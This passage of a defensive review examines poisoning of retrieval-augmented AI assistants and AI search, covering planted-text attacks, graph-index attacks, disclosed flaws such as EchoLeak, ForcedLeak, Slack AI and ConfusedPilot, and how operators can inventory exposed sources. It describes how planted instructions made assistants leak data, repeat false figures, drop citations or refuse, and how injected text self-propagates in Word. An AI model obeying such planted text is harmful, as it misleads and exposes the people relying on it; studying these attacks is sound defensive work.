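Splitting planted texts into passages during ingestion explains much of the fall. One passage may hold the words that match the question and the next the false answer, so neither works well alone. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words. At the paper's ratio of 40 tokens to about 32 words, that is roughly 143 tokens, too long for a 128-token passage. Two attacks are therefore not comparable just because they plant the same number of texts. *ToxicRAG* allows each attack one document per question, but lists as a limitation that the attacks differ in document length and in the number of calls to the model that writes the documents.

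How much protection comes from cutting documents into passages depends on the operator's settings. Hu and colleagues found that some of the earlier attacks worked better with longer passages. Bedrock's default passages are longer than an average AuthChain text, and OpenAI's longer, overlapping ones keep any text of up to 400 tokens whole in at least one passage. A 30-word email to the invoice mailbox stays whole because it is shorter than a passage.

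Rewording the question also made the earlier attacks less successful. Hu and colleagues reported a further loss of 40–50%, while Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG lost about ten points on comparable tests. The number of planted texts may explain the difference. With five texts, a search using the reworded question can miss one or two and still retrieve the rest, but an attack with a single text fails if that text isn't retrieved.

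The researchers then trained their own attack, a language model of 600 million parameters that writes planted text. During training, the model earned a reward when its text worked against stand-in systems, survived cutting and rewording, and read fluently. With the same single planted text, it produced these results on the Harry Potter questions with Llama3-8b:

| Condition | Confundo | AuthChain |
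|---|---|---|
| Exact question | 88% | 54% |
| Reworded question | 81% | A further loss of 40–50% |
| Exact question, with a reranker | 78% | 55% |

A reranker is a second model that re-scores the retrieved passages before the answering model reads them. Adding one lowered Confundo's success rate by ten points and did not change AuthChain's. When the researchers reworded both the question and the retrieved passages, Confundo still succeeded 73% of the time. The retriever returned Confundo's text for every exact question, so the 12% of attempts that failed did so because the answering model did not repeat the false answer.

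Two features of the test favour Confundo. The main retriever was one of the three the researchers used as stand-ins during training, though retrieval stayed near-perfect with three others, including plain keyword search. Most of the answering models were small, but the success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These questions resemble the clerk's more than most do. One asks which Hogwarts house now has the Quaffle, and the answer depends on the moment in a particular match. A model is unlikely to know it without the right passage, as with Northgate's account number. Such questions may show better than television trivia how well planted text works when the correct answer is a private fact.

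The older success rates are higher than the older methods would achieve against a system that splits long documents into short passages and takes questions in people's own words. The risk to such a system is closer to the older figures, though, because an attacker who prepares for those conditions can recover most of the drop in success rate with one text of about 30 words.

### The retriever and the model

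Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how the retriever measures similarity. Cosine similarity ignores how large the numbers in an embedding are, while a dot product gives larger ones a higher score, so an attacker has more room to raise the score. Zhang and colleagues tested Phantom, an attack that makes a system refuse any question containing a chosen word. On Natural Questions, it never succeeded with cosine similarity but succeeded 97% of the time with the dot product. An operator whose retriever uses the dot product would badly underestimate the risk if they saw only the cosine result.

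Systems that decide when to search are harder to compare. In the same benchmark, a design called FLARE resisted planted text well because it retrieves only when the model has low confidence in its first answer. The benchmark's questions are about public facts, so the model often didn't need to search. A finance assistant has to look up almost everything it is asked about suppliers, so this design would probably do little to protect it. Attacks also weakened in conversations of several turns, where the system rewrites each question using earlier turns and so changes the wording the attacker prepared for.

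Measures of exposure also differ between system designs. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares ordinary RAG with systems that work differently. For an agent that searches several times, the paper counts planted text as retrieved only if it appears in the first search. For a design that reads about 2,600 passages at once, it counts planted text anywhere among them. Exposure rates for different designs can't be compared without checking which rule applied to each.

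Zhang and colleagues tested ten answering models and found all of them vulnerable to planted text, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted it markedly better than the others. Those models and the ones tested in *Confundo* all date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little evidence on models released in 2026. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, but they added each planted text as a short document of its own and asked the question in the wording the attacker expected. Their figures therefore leave out the drop in success when a system cuts documents into pieces or a user words the question differently. They also did not test text trained to survive both changes, so the rate for GPT-5.5 in a system like the one in *Confundo* could be higher or lower than theirs.

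### What counts as a success

Many studies count an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appears in the reply, even if the reply warns against it. Dahal and Xiong scored one set of replies for both appearance and endorsement, using HotpotQA questions with one planted text each. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies, but a language model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed it. The judge could not decide about nine others, so the remaining 65 cannot all be counted as safe.

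Some of those 60 replies might have contained the attacker's answer even without the attack. The researchers also tested an index with no planted text, where telling the model to be wary of unreliable evidence cut the share of replies containing that answer by 13 percentage points. At least 13 in 100 replies must therefore have contained it without any attack. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping questions to which the system already gave the attacker's answer.

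Whether a defence appears to work can depend on how replies are scored. TrustRAG discards suspicious passages and asks the model to weigh the rest against its own knowledge. With TrustRAG on, the attacker's answer still appeared in 60 replies, but the number of replies endorsing it fell from 35 to 11. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 replies in which the false answer appeared only after they added TrustRAG, and found that 14 mentioned the answer while questioning or rejecting it.

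The same caution applies to the figures for GPT-5.5, since Zhurekbay and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. If newer models more often point out a conflict between passages, this method will overstate the attacker's success against them. *Architecture Matters* counts a success only if the reply contains the attacker's answer and does not give the right one. This stricter test might still count a reply as safe if it listed both account numbers and left the clerk to choose.

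Even a strict scoring rule can miss the effect of planted text. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested an assistant that answers questions about UK building rules. The thesis counted an attack as a success only if the reply contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. One test used planted notices of amendments that did not exist. All 18 replies repeated them, but many were scored as correct because the measurement they gave was right.

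A low success rate may also mean that the system has stopped being useful. Several of He's defences met their target only by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and they lowered accuracy on a clean index by up to 74 points. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%, while the other six defences left it between 31% and 62%. But TrustRAG often discarded all five retrieved passages when none was planted, and in most settings the system's accuracy fell more than 20 points below that of an undefended system that was not under attack. Reports of a defended system's success rate should also give its refusal rate and its accuracy on ordinary questions.

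Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. The highest rates in the Confundo paper, 95% to 98%, were for causing hallucinations. To count, a reply only had to leave out the right answer and be judged invented by a detector. Making the assistant give one particular wrong account number is harder. When the goal was a negative tone on controversial questions, Confundo raised the share of such replies from 6% to 60% with Qwen3-8b.

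### When the index is a graph

Some systems, such as Microsoft's GraphRAG and the open-source LightRAG, store a graph as well as passages. During ingestion, a language model picks out the people, companies and things that a document mentions and the relations between them, and the software links these into the graph. For the finance assistant, one link might join Northgate Packaging to its bank account and another to a contract. The graph helps with questions that need facts from several documents.

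Ordinary planted text does worse against such an index. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, ran PoisonedRAG on four sets of about 300 questions, each of which needed several facts:

| Question set | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
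| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

They give two reasons. The model that builds the graph may drop part of the planted text, or choose the legitimate account when it processes both together. The retriever also ranks well-connected items higher, and a newly planted one has few connections. *KEPo* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which planted text forms an isolated piece of the graph that ranks low. However, the formula that Liang and colleagues give for attacks that don't aim for a particular answer counts every wrong reply as a success, so rates calculated with it include mistakes that the system would have made anyway.

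Attacks designed for graphs succeed against them more often than general attacks do. Liang and colleagues built one that plants a false relation that several questions depend on, along with supporting text that gives it more connections. It succeeded on 76% to 96% of the questions against GraphRAG, and each piece of planted text affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, depending on the question set. In the finance assistant, one false link between Northgate and a bank could alter answers about payments, refunds and contract terms.

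An attacker who can edit existing documents may need to change very little text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that changing less than 0.05% of a collection's text cut the accuracy of a graph-based system from 95% to 50%. A more targeted version produced the attacker's chosen answers more than 93% of the time.

He compared the two kinds of attack on a single LightRAG index of 850 passages and got a different result. Ordinary planted text, at five passages per question, succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, and an attack on the graph succeeded on 22. He had registered the opposite prediction before running the tests. These rates are much lower than those in *GraphRAG under Fire*, but He's scoring was much stricter, and the thesis covers one system with one model.

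The thesis also found a route into the prompt that a passage filter does not cover. LightRAG gives the model descriptions of things and relations that it wrote during ingestion, with no record of which document they came from. He left a genuine amendment off the list of approved documents, so the filter withheld its passages. In 14 of the 16 measurable cases, the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions. Planted text also reached the model this way.

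## Which company sources accept text from outsiders

An attacker with an effective 30-word text still has to get it into the index. At Northgate's customer, emailing it to the invoice mailbox is enough. Mailboxes, web forms and support desks take in text from strangers, so connecting one to an assistant lets strangers contribute to its answers. The operator can't tell from a source's name whether outsiders can add text to it, and so needs a list of how text gets into each source.

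### Drawing up the list

The best place to start a list of sources is the settings of the ingestion software, which show what it copies. The operator should then check those settings against the index. Passages usually carry a link to the original document, so counting them by source will reveal any that the settings don't explain. Those may come from a connection that someone has since removed, or from an account that writes to the index directly. Such accounts belong on the list too.

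Google's assistant for companies can either copy a source's documents into an index or query the source live whenever someone asks a question, according to *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum. Text from a live source still reaches the model, even though the index contains no passages from it to count.

For each source, the operator should record who can write to it. It also helps to check how text arrives, because the wiki's permissions page lists the people with editing rights but probably not the script that copies supplier notices into the wiki.

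It also matters whether anyone reviews the text before it enters the index. A spam filter doesn't count as review because it doesn't check whether, for example, an account number is correct. A human reviewer may also miss text that the model reads. *Prompt injection în companie*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, warns that instructions can appear in low-contrast text, comments or other parts of a file that software extracts but readers overlook.

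A reviewer has only the time between writing and indexing to catch planted text. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured this delay for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They put false documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file store for companies, and repeated a question until the answer changed. This took 74 seconds with 100 genuine documents on the subject and one false one, and nearly seven minutes with 500 genuine and 50 false ones. The slowest change in any of their tests took about twelve minutes, so a weekly review of new files would come far too late.

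Finally, sources differ in whose answers planted text can change. Copilot and Slack's assistant search only what the person asking may read. This protects confidential files but does little against planted text, because the attacker wants the victim to have access. An email to one clerk can change the answers that clerk gets, while a file open to the whole company can change everyone's.

For the finance assistant, the finished list might look like this:

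| Source | Who can write | Review before indexing | Delay | Whose questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance wiki | A dozen finance staff | None | Up to an hour | All finance staff |
| Contracts drive | All staff, plus guests from suppliers and law firms | None | Up to an hour | All finance staff |
| Invoice mailbox | Anyone with an email account | Spam filter only | A few minutes | All finance staff |
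| The index itself | The ingestion account and its administrators | None | None | All finance staff |

The last column is the same in every row. The AI can use an email from a stranger to answer the same questions as the wiki page that the finance department maintains.

### Email, calendar invitations and shared documents

Email is usually the company source most open to outsiders. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. They called the attack EchoLeak. A later case study by Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, stresses that the sender needed no account at the victim's company and that the email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.

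The sender could not know what the employee would ask. techwormom.pages.dev, a site that relays technology news, reports that the researchers therefore wrote a long email, or several emails, to match many likely questions. Cutting documents into passages weakened most of the single texts in the *Confundo* tests, but it helps the attacker when the email is long. The site's account of the method is second-hand, though it fits what is known about how retrievers rank passages.

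Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It finished the fix in May 2025, four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

The same research team, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, attacked Copilot by email again in 2026. Using AI agents to write and test the messages, they found three separate ways to get data out, which they named ReLeak. Copilot picked up the planted email while handling an ordinary request, and the employee did not have to open it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft patched all three and that Cato knew of no affected customers. The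 researchers complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak, because an outsider's email could still steer the assistant.

Anyone who knows an employee's address can send a calendar invitation with text in its description field. Invitations are easy to overlook as a source because few people think of them as documents. In June 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that an invitation, an email or a shared document could each carry instructions into Gemini Enterprise, a flaw they named GeminiJack (SecurityWeek, *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*). The planted text took effect when an employee's routine search retrieved it.

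Google fixed the flaw by changing how its products use retrieval and indexing and by separating Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related search product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. SC Media adds that Google did not disclose the technical details, so customers cannot tell from outside how much the change protects against planted text that makes a false claim but does not send data out.

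Shared documents should be listed separately wherever staff can invite people from other companies. For example, a supplier's lawyer with a guest account can save a file to the contracts drive, even though the drive looks like an internal source, and the account may stay active after the contract ends. The operator should count guests separately from staff and look for folders that anyone with a link can edit.

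### Web forms, support tickets and supplier feeds

A form on a company's website lets anyone write into its records. Salesforce's customer-management software has a feature called Web-to-Lead that stores each submission as a sales lead, a record of a possible customer. In 2025, Noma Security showed that text in the form's description field could steer Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The text sat in the record until an employee asked the agent to process that lead (Apostol, 2025, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*). The flaw, called ForcedLeak, affected every Agentforce customer with Web-to-Lead switched on, according to *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (The Hacker News, 2025).

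Salesforce responded by limiting where agents can send their output. It enforced a list of trusted web addresses and took back control of an expired domain that attackers could have used. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that customers were also advised to search their existing leads for unusual submissions. This was necessary because the patch left old submissions in the records. The patch also didn't stop strangers from writing into the form, which exists to accept text from them. The address list wouldn't stop someone from planting a false claim for the agent to repeat to a salesperson, because that doesn't require sending anything to an outside address.

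The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) describes another case involving public forms, from April 2026. Capsule Security found that attackers could use the forms to steer both Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches. The details deserve some caution because the source is an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

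Support tickets have the same weakness as forms, and they tend to be kept longer. A ticket contains the customer's own words, and support teams often index closed tickets so that the assistant can reuse old solutions. If the assistant also answers customers directly, one customer's text may affect its reply to another. The review a ticket gets is often just an employee reading it to solve the problem, without checking whether each statement is true.

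A supplier feed automatically imports text from another company, such as a catalogue, a price list or product data. The supplier's staff can write to it, as can anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems, and none of these people appear in the customer's own permissions. None of the disclosed cases covered here used a feed. Playtech describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent compares offers from several suppliers and one offer contains text that presents an extra task as a normal step in the comparison.

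Records that software writes can also contain text from outsiders. A server log may store whatever a visitor's browser sends, and an assistant that helps engineers read logs will read that too. *The Trifecta*, by the security firm Tenable, showed that attackers could plant instructions for Google's cloud assistant in log entries. Google has fixed the flaw. A company that indexes its logs or error reports should list them as open to outsiders, even though no outsider has an account. If the assistant searches the web, the list should also include websites that anyone can edit, which the next section covers.

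### Chat channels, wikis and shared drives

Usually only staff and invited guests can post in a company's chat. The risk is that one post can affect the answers to many people's questions. In 2024, the security firm PromptArmor created a public channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, with the attacker as its only member, and posted instructions there. Slack AI, the assistant that answers from a company's messages, used that post when another user asked for a secret key he had stored in a private channel, and again when someone asked for a summary of a manager's messages. The users had not joined the attacker's channel, but Slack AI searched every public channel in the workspace.

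PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* also shows why the source was hard to trace. The answer about the key cited only the user's private channel, although the summary did cite the attacker's channel. Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and said that letting all members search public channels was intended. It announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, which notes that the attacker had to belong to the same workspace. Recording Slack as a staff-only source would therefore have correctly described who could write to it but understated the exposure.

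The case also shows how a list of sources can go out of date. On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to answer from uploaded files and connected Google Drive files as well as messages. Unless administrators switched this off, an assistant they had approved to read chat messages could now also read documents from anywhere. An operator should review the list whenever the vendor adds a source.

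Wikis and shared drives are usually open to fewer writers than mailboxes are, and people trust them more. The attacker in ConfusedPilot is an employee who can save a file to a shared drive but has no access to the victim's other documents. She writes a false sales report, and an executive later asks Copilot about sales. In the researchers' test, Copilot at first gave the figures from both the false report and the genuine one, with links to each, so the executive could see that they conflicted. It gave only the false figures after the researchers added an instruction to the false report telling it to disregard other documents. A second instruction made Copilot leave out the citation, and a third made it refuse to discuss the subject, even though the genuine report was still there.

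Those are single worked examples, so they don't show how often a false document without instructions would fail. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, false articles without instructions still changed most answers.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also found that deleted text briefly keeps its effect. Copilot went on using the false report for about 42 seconds after they deleted the document, and for about 74 seconds when they removed the text but kept the document. Genuine confidential text lasted longer, nearly three minutes on average. An employee who follows the citation during that time reaches a dead link and cannot see who wrote the file. These times describe one product in 2024, and an index that copies its sources once a week could hold deleted text for days. The researchers suggest defences and report no change by Microsoft.

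### Second-hand entry

Suppose someone posing as Northgate's accounts department emails the clerk a new account number, and the clerk copies it into the supplier page on the wiki so colleagues can find it easily. The index now lists the finance wiki as the source of the false number and a trusted employee as its author. Deleting the email would not remove the number from the index. Limits on who can edit the wiki, which a later section covers, would not have prevented this, because the clerk is allowed to edit the page.

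Outside text can reach a trusted source second-hand when staff or software copy it there. PromptArmor warned that an employee might download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to a Slack channel, in which case the attacker would need no access to the workspace. The firm had finished testing before Slack AI began to read files, so it had not tested this attack, but it considered it highly likely to work.

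RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe the same thing happening with false answers. A user asks Copilot about sales, gets the planted figures and puts them in a new report. The attacker can then delete the original, and Copilot will keep supplying the figures from the new report to anyone who asks. Copilot could still write a new document from removed text for about 39 seconds, but not once the researchers had deleted the whole source document. These limits give little protection if someone used the text before it was deleted.

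*Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a blog post by Håkon Måløy on En Klype Salt, demonstrates an attack through Copilot in Microsoft Word. An employee writes a financial report using an outside document as source material, perhaps a market analysis from a website that an attacker has broken into. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot alter figures in the report and copy the instructions into it, so no employee has to retype them. When a colleague later uses the report as source material, the same thing happens to the next document, even without the original analysis.

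In Måløy's scenario the user picks the source document, so no retriever has to find it. But employees save finished reports to shared drives, and an assistant that indexes the drive will take in the altered figures in those reports. Text from a stranger's website thus reaches the index in a document with an employee's name on it.

Microsoft tried twice to stop the attack. A new editing feature in April 2026 blocked Måløy's original instructions, but he reproduced the attack with different ones on the day he verified the fix. In July, Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and a day later he succeeded again with GPT-5.6. The attack still worked when he published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report. He advised customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments before giving them to Copilot, and check the result before sharing it. Reviewers will miss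 invisible instructions unless they look at the extracted text.

AI agents can make this copying routine. Some write meeting notes, summarise tickets or keep a memory of earlier tasks, and their output is often saved in the same wiki or drive that feeds the index. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* for October 2026, automated workflows can now search and carry out actions in Confluence, a wiki product, and Jira, a ticket tracker, when these are hosted on a company's own servers. If a workflow reads tickets and writes wiki pages, anyone who can open a ticket can in effect write to the wiki. The agent might drop the planted sentence when it summarises, as the models that build graph indexes sometimes do. It might also restate the sentence in the company's style, under the agent's name, with nothing to show that a customer wrote it.

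The list can cover second-hand entry by also recording where each trusted source's authors get their text. In the finance wiki, staff might copy supplier details from email, and an agent might post weekly summaries of the invoice mailbox. The agent matters more because it copies text every week without anyone reading it first. Playtech points out that storing a text inside the company doesn't turn its sentences into authorised instructions. Storing it doesn't make its facts more reliable either, so an account number from an email is only as reliable as the email.

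### Demonstrations and real attacks

All eight company cases above are demonstrations by researchers, not known attacks by criminals or rivals. Tenable's work on logs was also a demonstration.

| Case | Who found it | Reported and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | PromptArmor | Reported and patched in August 2024 |
| ConfusedPilot | RoyChowdhury and colleagues | Published in 2024, no fix reported in the paper |
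| EchoLeak | Aim Security | Reported January 2025, fixed May 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Noma Security | Reported June 2025, fixed by November 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Noma Security | Reported July 2025, fixed by September 2025 |
| Public forms in Copilot Studio and Agentforce | Capsule Security | Patched by April 2026 |
| Copilot in Word | Håkon Måløy | Reported March 2026, still open on 28 July 2026 |
| ReLeak | Cato Networks | Patched September to November 2026 |

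The companies have said little about harm, but what they have said is mostly reassuring. Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak and Cato's on ReLeak are the clearest. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) has conflicting entries on GeminiJack. In one, Google fixed the flaw before any harm occurred, while another refers to direct harm. Software wrote these classifications from news reports, so the mention of direct harm is weak evidence that there was a victim.

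The count is a poor guide to how often real attacks happen. These cases became public because researchers wanted to publish them, while a company that paid the wrong account after a planted email might blame the clerk and never check the index. Security firms found six of the eight, and they have a reason to exaggerate the danger because they sell services. But the vendors patched all six, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real.

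Those six aimed to steal data or lure someone to a malicious link. The other two, ConfusedPilot and the Word demonstration, changed what the assistant told people or wrote for them, which is the danger the finance clerk faces. They are also the only two without a reported fix.

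## Public pages that anyone can edit and AI search cites

Northgate's customer can stop indexing its invoice mailbox or let fewer people edit the finance wiki, but it has no such control over the web. If the finance assistant can also search online and the clerk asks it for the phone number of Northgate's accounts department, the number may come from Northgate's own site or from a forum comment that a stranger posted that morning.

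Products that search the web and write an answer, such as ChatGPT's search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, draw heavily on user-generated content, which the public posts on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia or forums. Someone who wants to cancel a broadband contract often learns more from people who have done it than from the provider. The same sites also carry jokes and advertising. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) recall in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

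### Who controls the page

Inside a company, the person who runs the index can usually ask whoever runs a source to change its permissions. On the public web, each site decides who can post and moderates by its own rules, and the AI search company has no more say than any other reader. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, call this a citation–governance gap, because one organisation controls who can publish and another decides which pages support an answer. A moderator may reasonably leave up a post that praises an unknown company, since it does little harm among forty other opinions, but an AI search product can then present that company as one of three recommendations.

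Some AI search operators do not run the search index they use. The three research systems that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov attacked get their results from Serper, a paid interface to Google's search engine, so their operators cannot delete a page from the index.

The operator can still refuse pages from some sites, limit how many it takes from each, or give public pages less weight than controlled ones, using the trust tiers that the next section describes. It can also tell the user what kind of page an answer came from. All of these measures act after someone has planted the text.

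A few companies own both an AI search product and some of the sites it cites. Liu and colleagues found that 24.4% of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin went to Baidu's own sites, nearly 14 times those sites' share on other platforms. In ByteDance's Doubao, 25.9% of citations went to ByteDance's sites. These companies could set posting rules with their own AI search in mind. ByteDance's news site Toutiao requires writers to have at least 1,000 followers before they can publish articles, but the researchers found that a paying customer could get around this rule.

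### Thirteen words on one page

Deep-research agents are AI systems that turn one question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech found that the searches often returned the same pages, so running many searches may dilute a single planted text less than one might expect.

One study ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling Amazon Prime, brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and cryptocurrency. User-generated content accounted for 16.7% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved the same public page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

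The researchers chose topics where public advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so those shares do not describe web search in general. For weight-loss supplements, hardly any public pages recurred, perhaps because health authorities' pages filled the results.

To avoid putting false text on the real web, the researchers wrote software that sat between the agent and the search service. When a search returned the public page they had selected for that topic, the software added a sentence to the page's snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows with each result. The added sentence was about 13 words long and promoted something that does not exist. If the search did not return that page, the agent got its normal results. Such agents usually see only the snippet of a Reddit page, since Reddit blocks simple downloads.

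| With one altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent received the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Of those runs, reports that named the invented thing | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All runs: reports that named the invented thing | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| All runs: reports that cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |

The third row is the product of the first two, as the rule for a changed answer requires. The results show that the 38–51% in the second row is the share of reports that named the invented thing once the agent had received the altered page, although the study's abstract describes it as the share that cited the planted text. Over all runs, 22–37% of reports named the invented thing.

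One of the invented things was a Mexican restaurant near Austin. After the software added 12 words to the snippet of a Reddit thread, Co-STORM's report listed the restaurant among real ones as highly recommended and cited the thread. Co-STORM cited every altered page it received but named the invented thing in only about half of the reports that cited one.

How often the reports named the planted product depended heavily on the subject. In runs that received an altered page about alternatives to the AAA, the American motoring club, 67% of Co-STORM's reports, all of STORM's and 45% of OmniThink's named the invented roadside service. For an invented cryptocurrency, the figures were 30%, 0% and 22%. The researchers suggest that an unknown roadside company fits naturally into such an answer, while the model may be less likely to accept an unknown currency.

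Longer pages diluted the planted text but gave limited protection. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three threads per topic. These additions made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. When the agents received an altered thread, 52.5% of Co-STORM's reports, 40.6% of STORM's and 29.7% of OmniThink's named the invented thing. Co-STORM and STORM did not judge the parts of a page separately, so a page that came up in a search could bring its newest comment with it. OmniThink cut pages into pieces and kept only the three closest in meaning to each section of its report. This was the strongest filter of the three, but 76% of OmniThink's reports still cited an altered thread when the agent had received one.

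The snippet test probably makes the attack look easier than it would be on the live web. The software always put the planted sentence into the snippet, whereas a real search engine chooses which words to show and might never show a new comment. No moderator could delete the sentence either, and the researchers did not measure how long such posts survive. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, wrote the reports. However, the planted text was at the end of a thread, the least favourable position for an attacker.

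The researchers could not attack the commercial agents without publishing false text on real sites, which they considered unethical, so they counted the sources that those agents cited for the same 176 questions. User-generated content made up 623 of the 5,157 citations (12.1%) from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 3 of the 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's Deep Research. The low count doesn't prove that OpenAI's agent is safe, since an agent may use a page without citing it.

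### What it costs to leave public pages out

The simplest defence is to discard user-generated content before the model reads it. The researchers ran Co-STORM on all the questions again with eight sites blocked: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. The agent did not search for replacement sources, so the reports averaged 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

The paper's abstract says that the block degrades the reports, which is plausible, but the measured loss was small. A model that graded the reports gave them an average of 4.26 out of 5, compared with 4.30 before the block. A measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and would barely fall if the reports lost first-hand experience. An operator therefore has little idea how much the block harms answers.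 The harm could be large for a question about how customers got a refund, but it should be close to nothing for Northgate's phone number, because no forum is a better source for that than Northgate itself.

A block list also covers only the sites on it. It misses smaller forums and ordinary websites that someone has broken into.

The other defences they examined look weaker, though the evidence varies. They calculated that having a model screen every public page would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and that screening all pages would add 33–61%, but they did not test how much planted text screening would catch. They did test filters for unnatural wording, which were little better than guessing. The planted sentences were more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter that removed awkward text would have removed real people's posts and kept the false ones.

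They also checked whether the finished reports looked suspicious. Each poisoned report was more similar to the clean report for the same question than clean reports on different questions within the same topic were to one another. This comparison favors the attacker, because reports on different questions naturally differ more. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. In any case, an operator would have no clean report to compare with.

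### What a new account can publish

The Cornell Tech tests simulate posting planted text, but Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai posted theirs on real sites. Their results therefore show how hard the sites themselves make it to plant text.

They first measured what AI search cites. In March 2026, they put 120 questions, once each, to ten products: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, and the Chinese services DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites, and more than a third of the citations came from Grok. Each product's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. On average, about eight of a product's ten most-cited sites let ordinary people publish something. Many of these sites also carry professional work, so members of the public may not have written most of the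 cited pages.

The researchers then tested access to 22 publishing sites by trying to register three accounts on each and publishing up to 20 harmless posts from every account that worked. Fifteen of the sites had low or medium barriers to both registration and posting. Eighteen sites approved posts within minutes or showed no delay.

Reddit was one of the harder sites to plant text on. It required new accounts to have karma, the points users earn from other people's votes, and its communities were strict about deleting posts. Most of the public pages in the Cornell Tech study were on Reddit, so an attacker there would need an established account and a comment that moderators don't delete. The simulation did not include either requirement.

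Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI search would pick up their own articles. They wrote about an invented engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers. They published an article on each subject on nine sites, and put made-up figures or names in each article to show whether an answer had used it. They asked all ten products about the three subjects every day for a week.

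Eight of the ten cited an article about the invented protocol within seven days. DeepSeek and Qwen did not.

| Subject of the articles | Products that cited them | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

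The last two columns include only the answers that a product gave from the day it first cited the articles. Over the whole week, across all products and subjects, 17.5% of the answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a made-up detail. Some products cited an article without using its content. Perplexity, for example, cited the articles about the protocol in 37% of its answers after the first citation and never repeated a made-up detail.

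Nobody else had written about the protocol, so the articles had no competing pages. Many pages already covered the programmers question, and the articles had much less effect on it. Competition cannot fully explain the difference, because the keyboard was also new to the web. But the keyboard questions asked what to buy, so the answers could recommend real keyboards instead. Liu and colleagues say their test cannot separate the causes, because the subject, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

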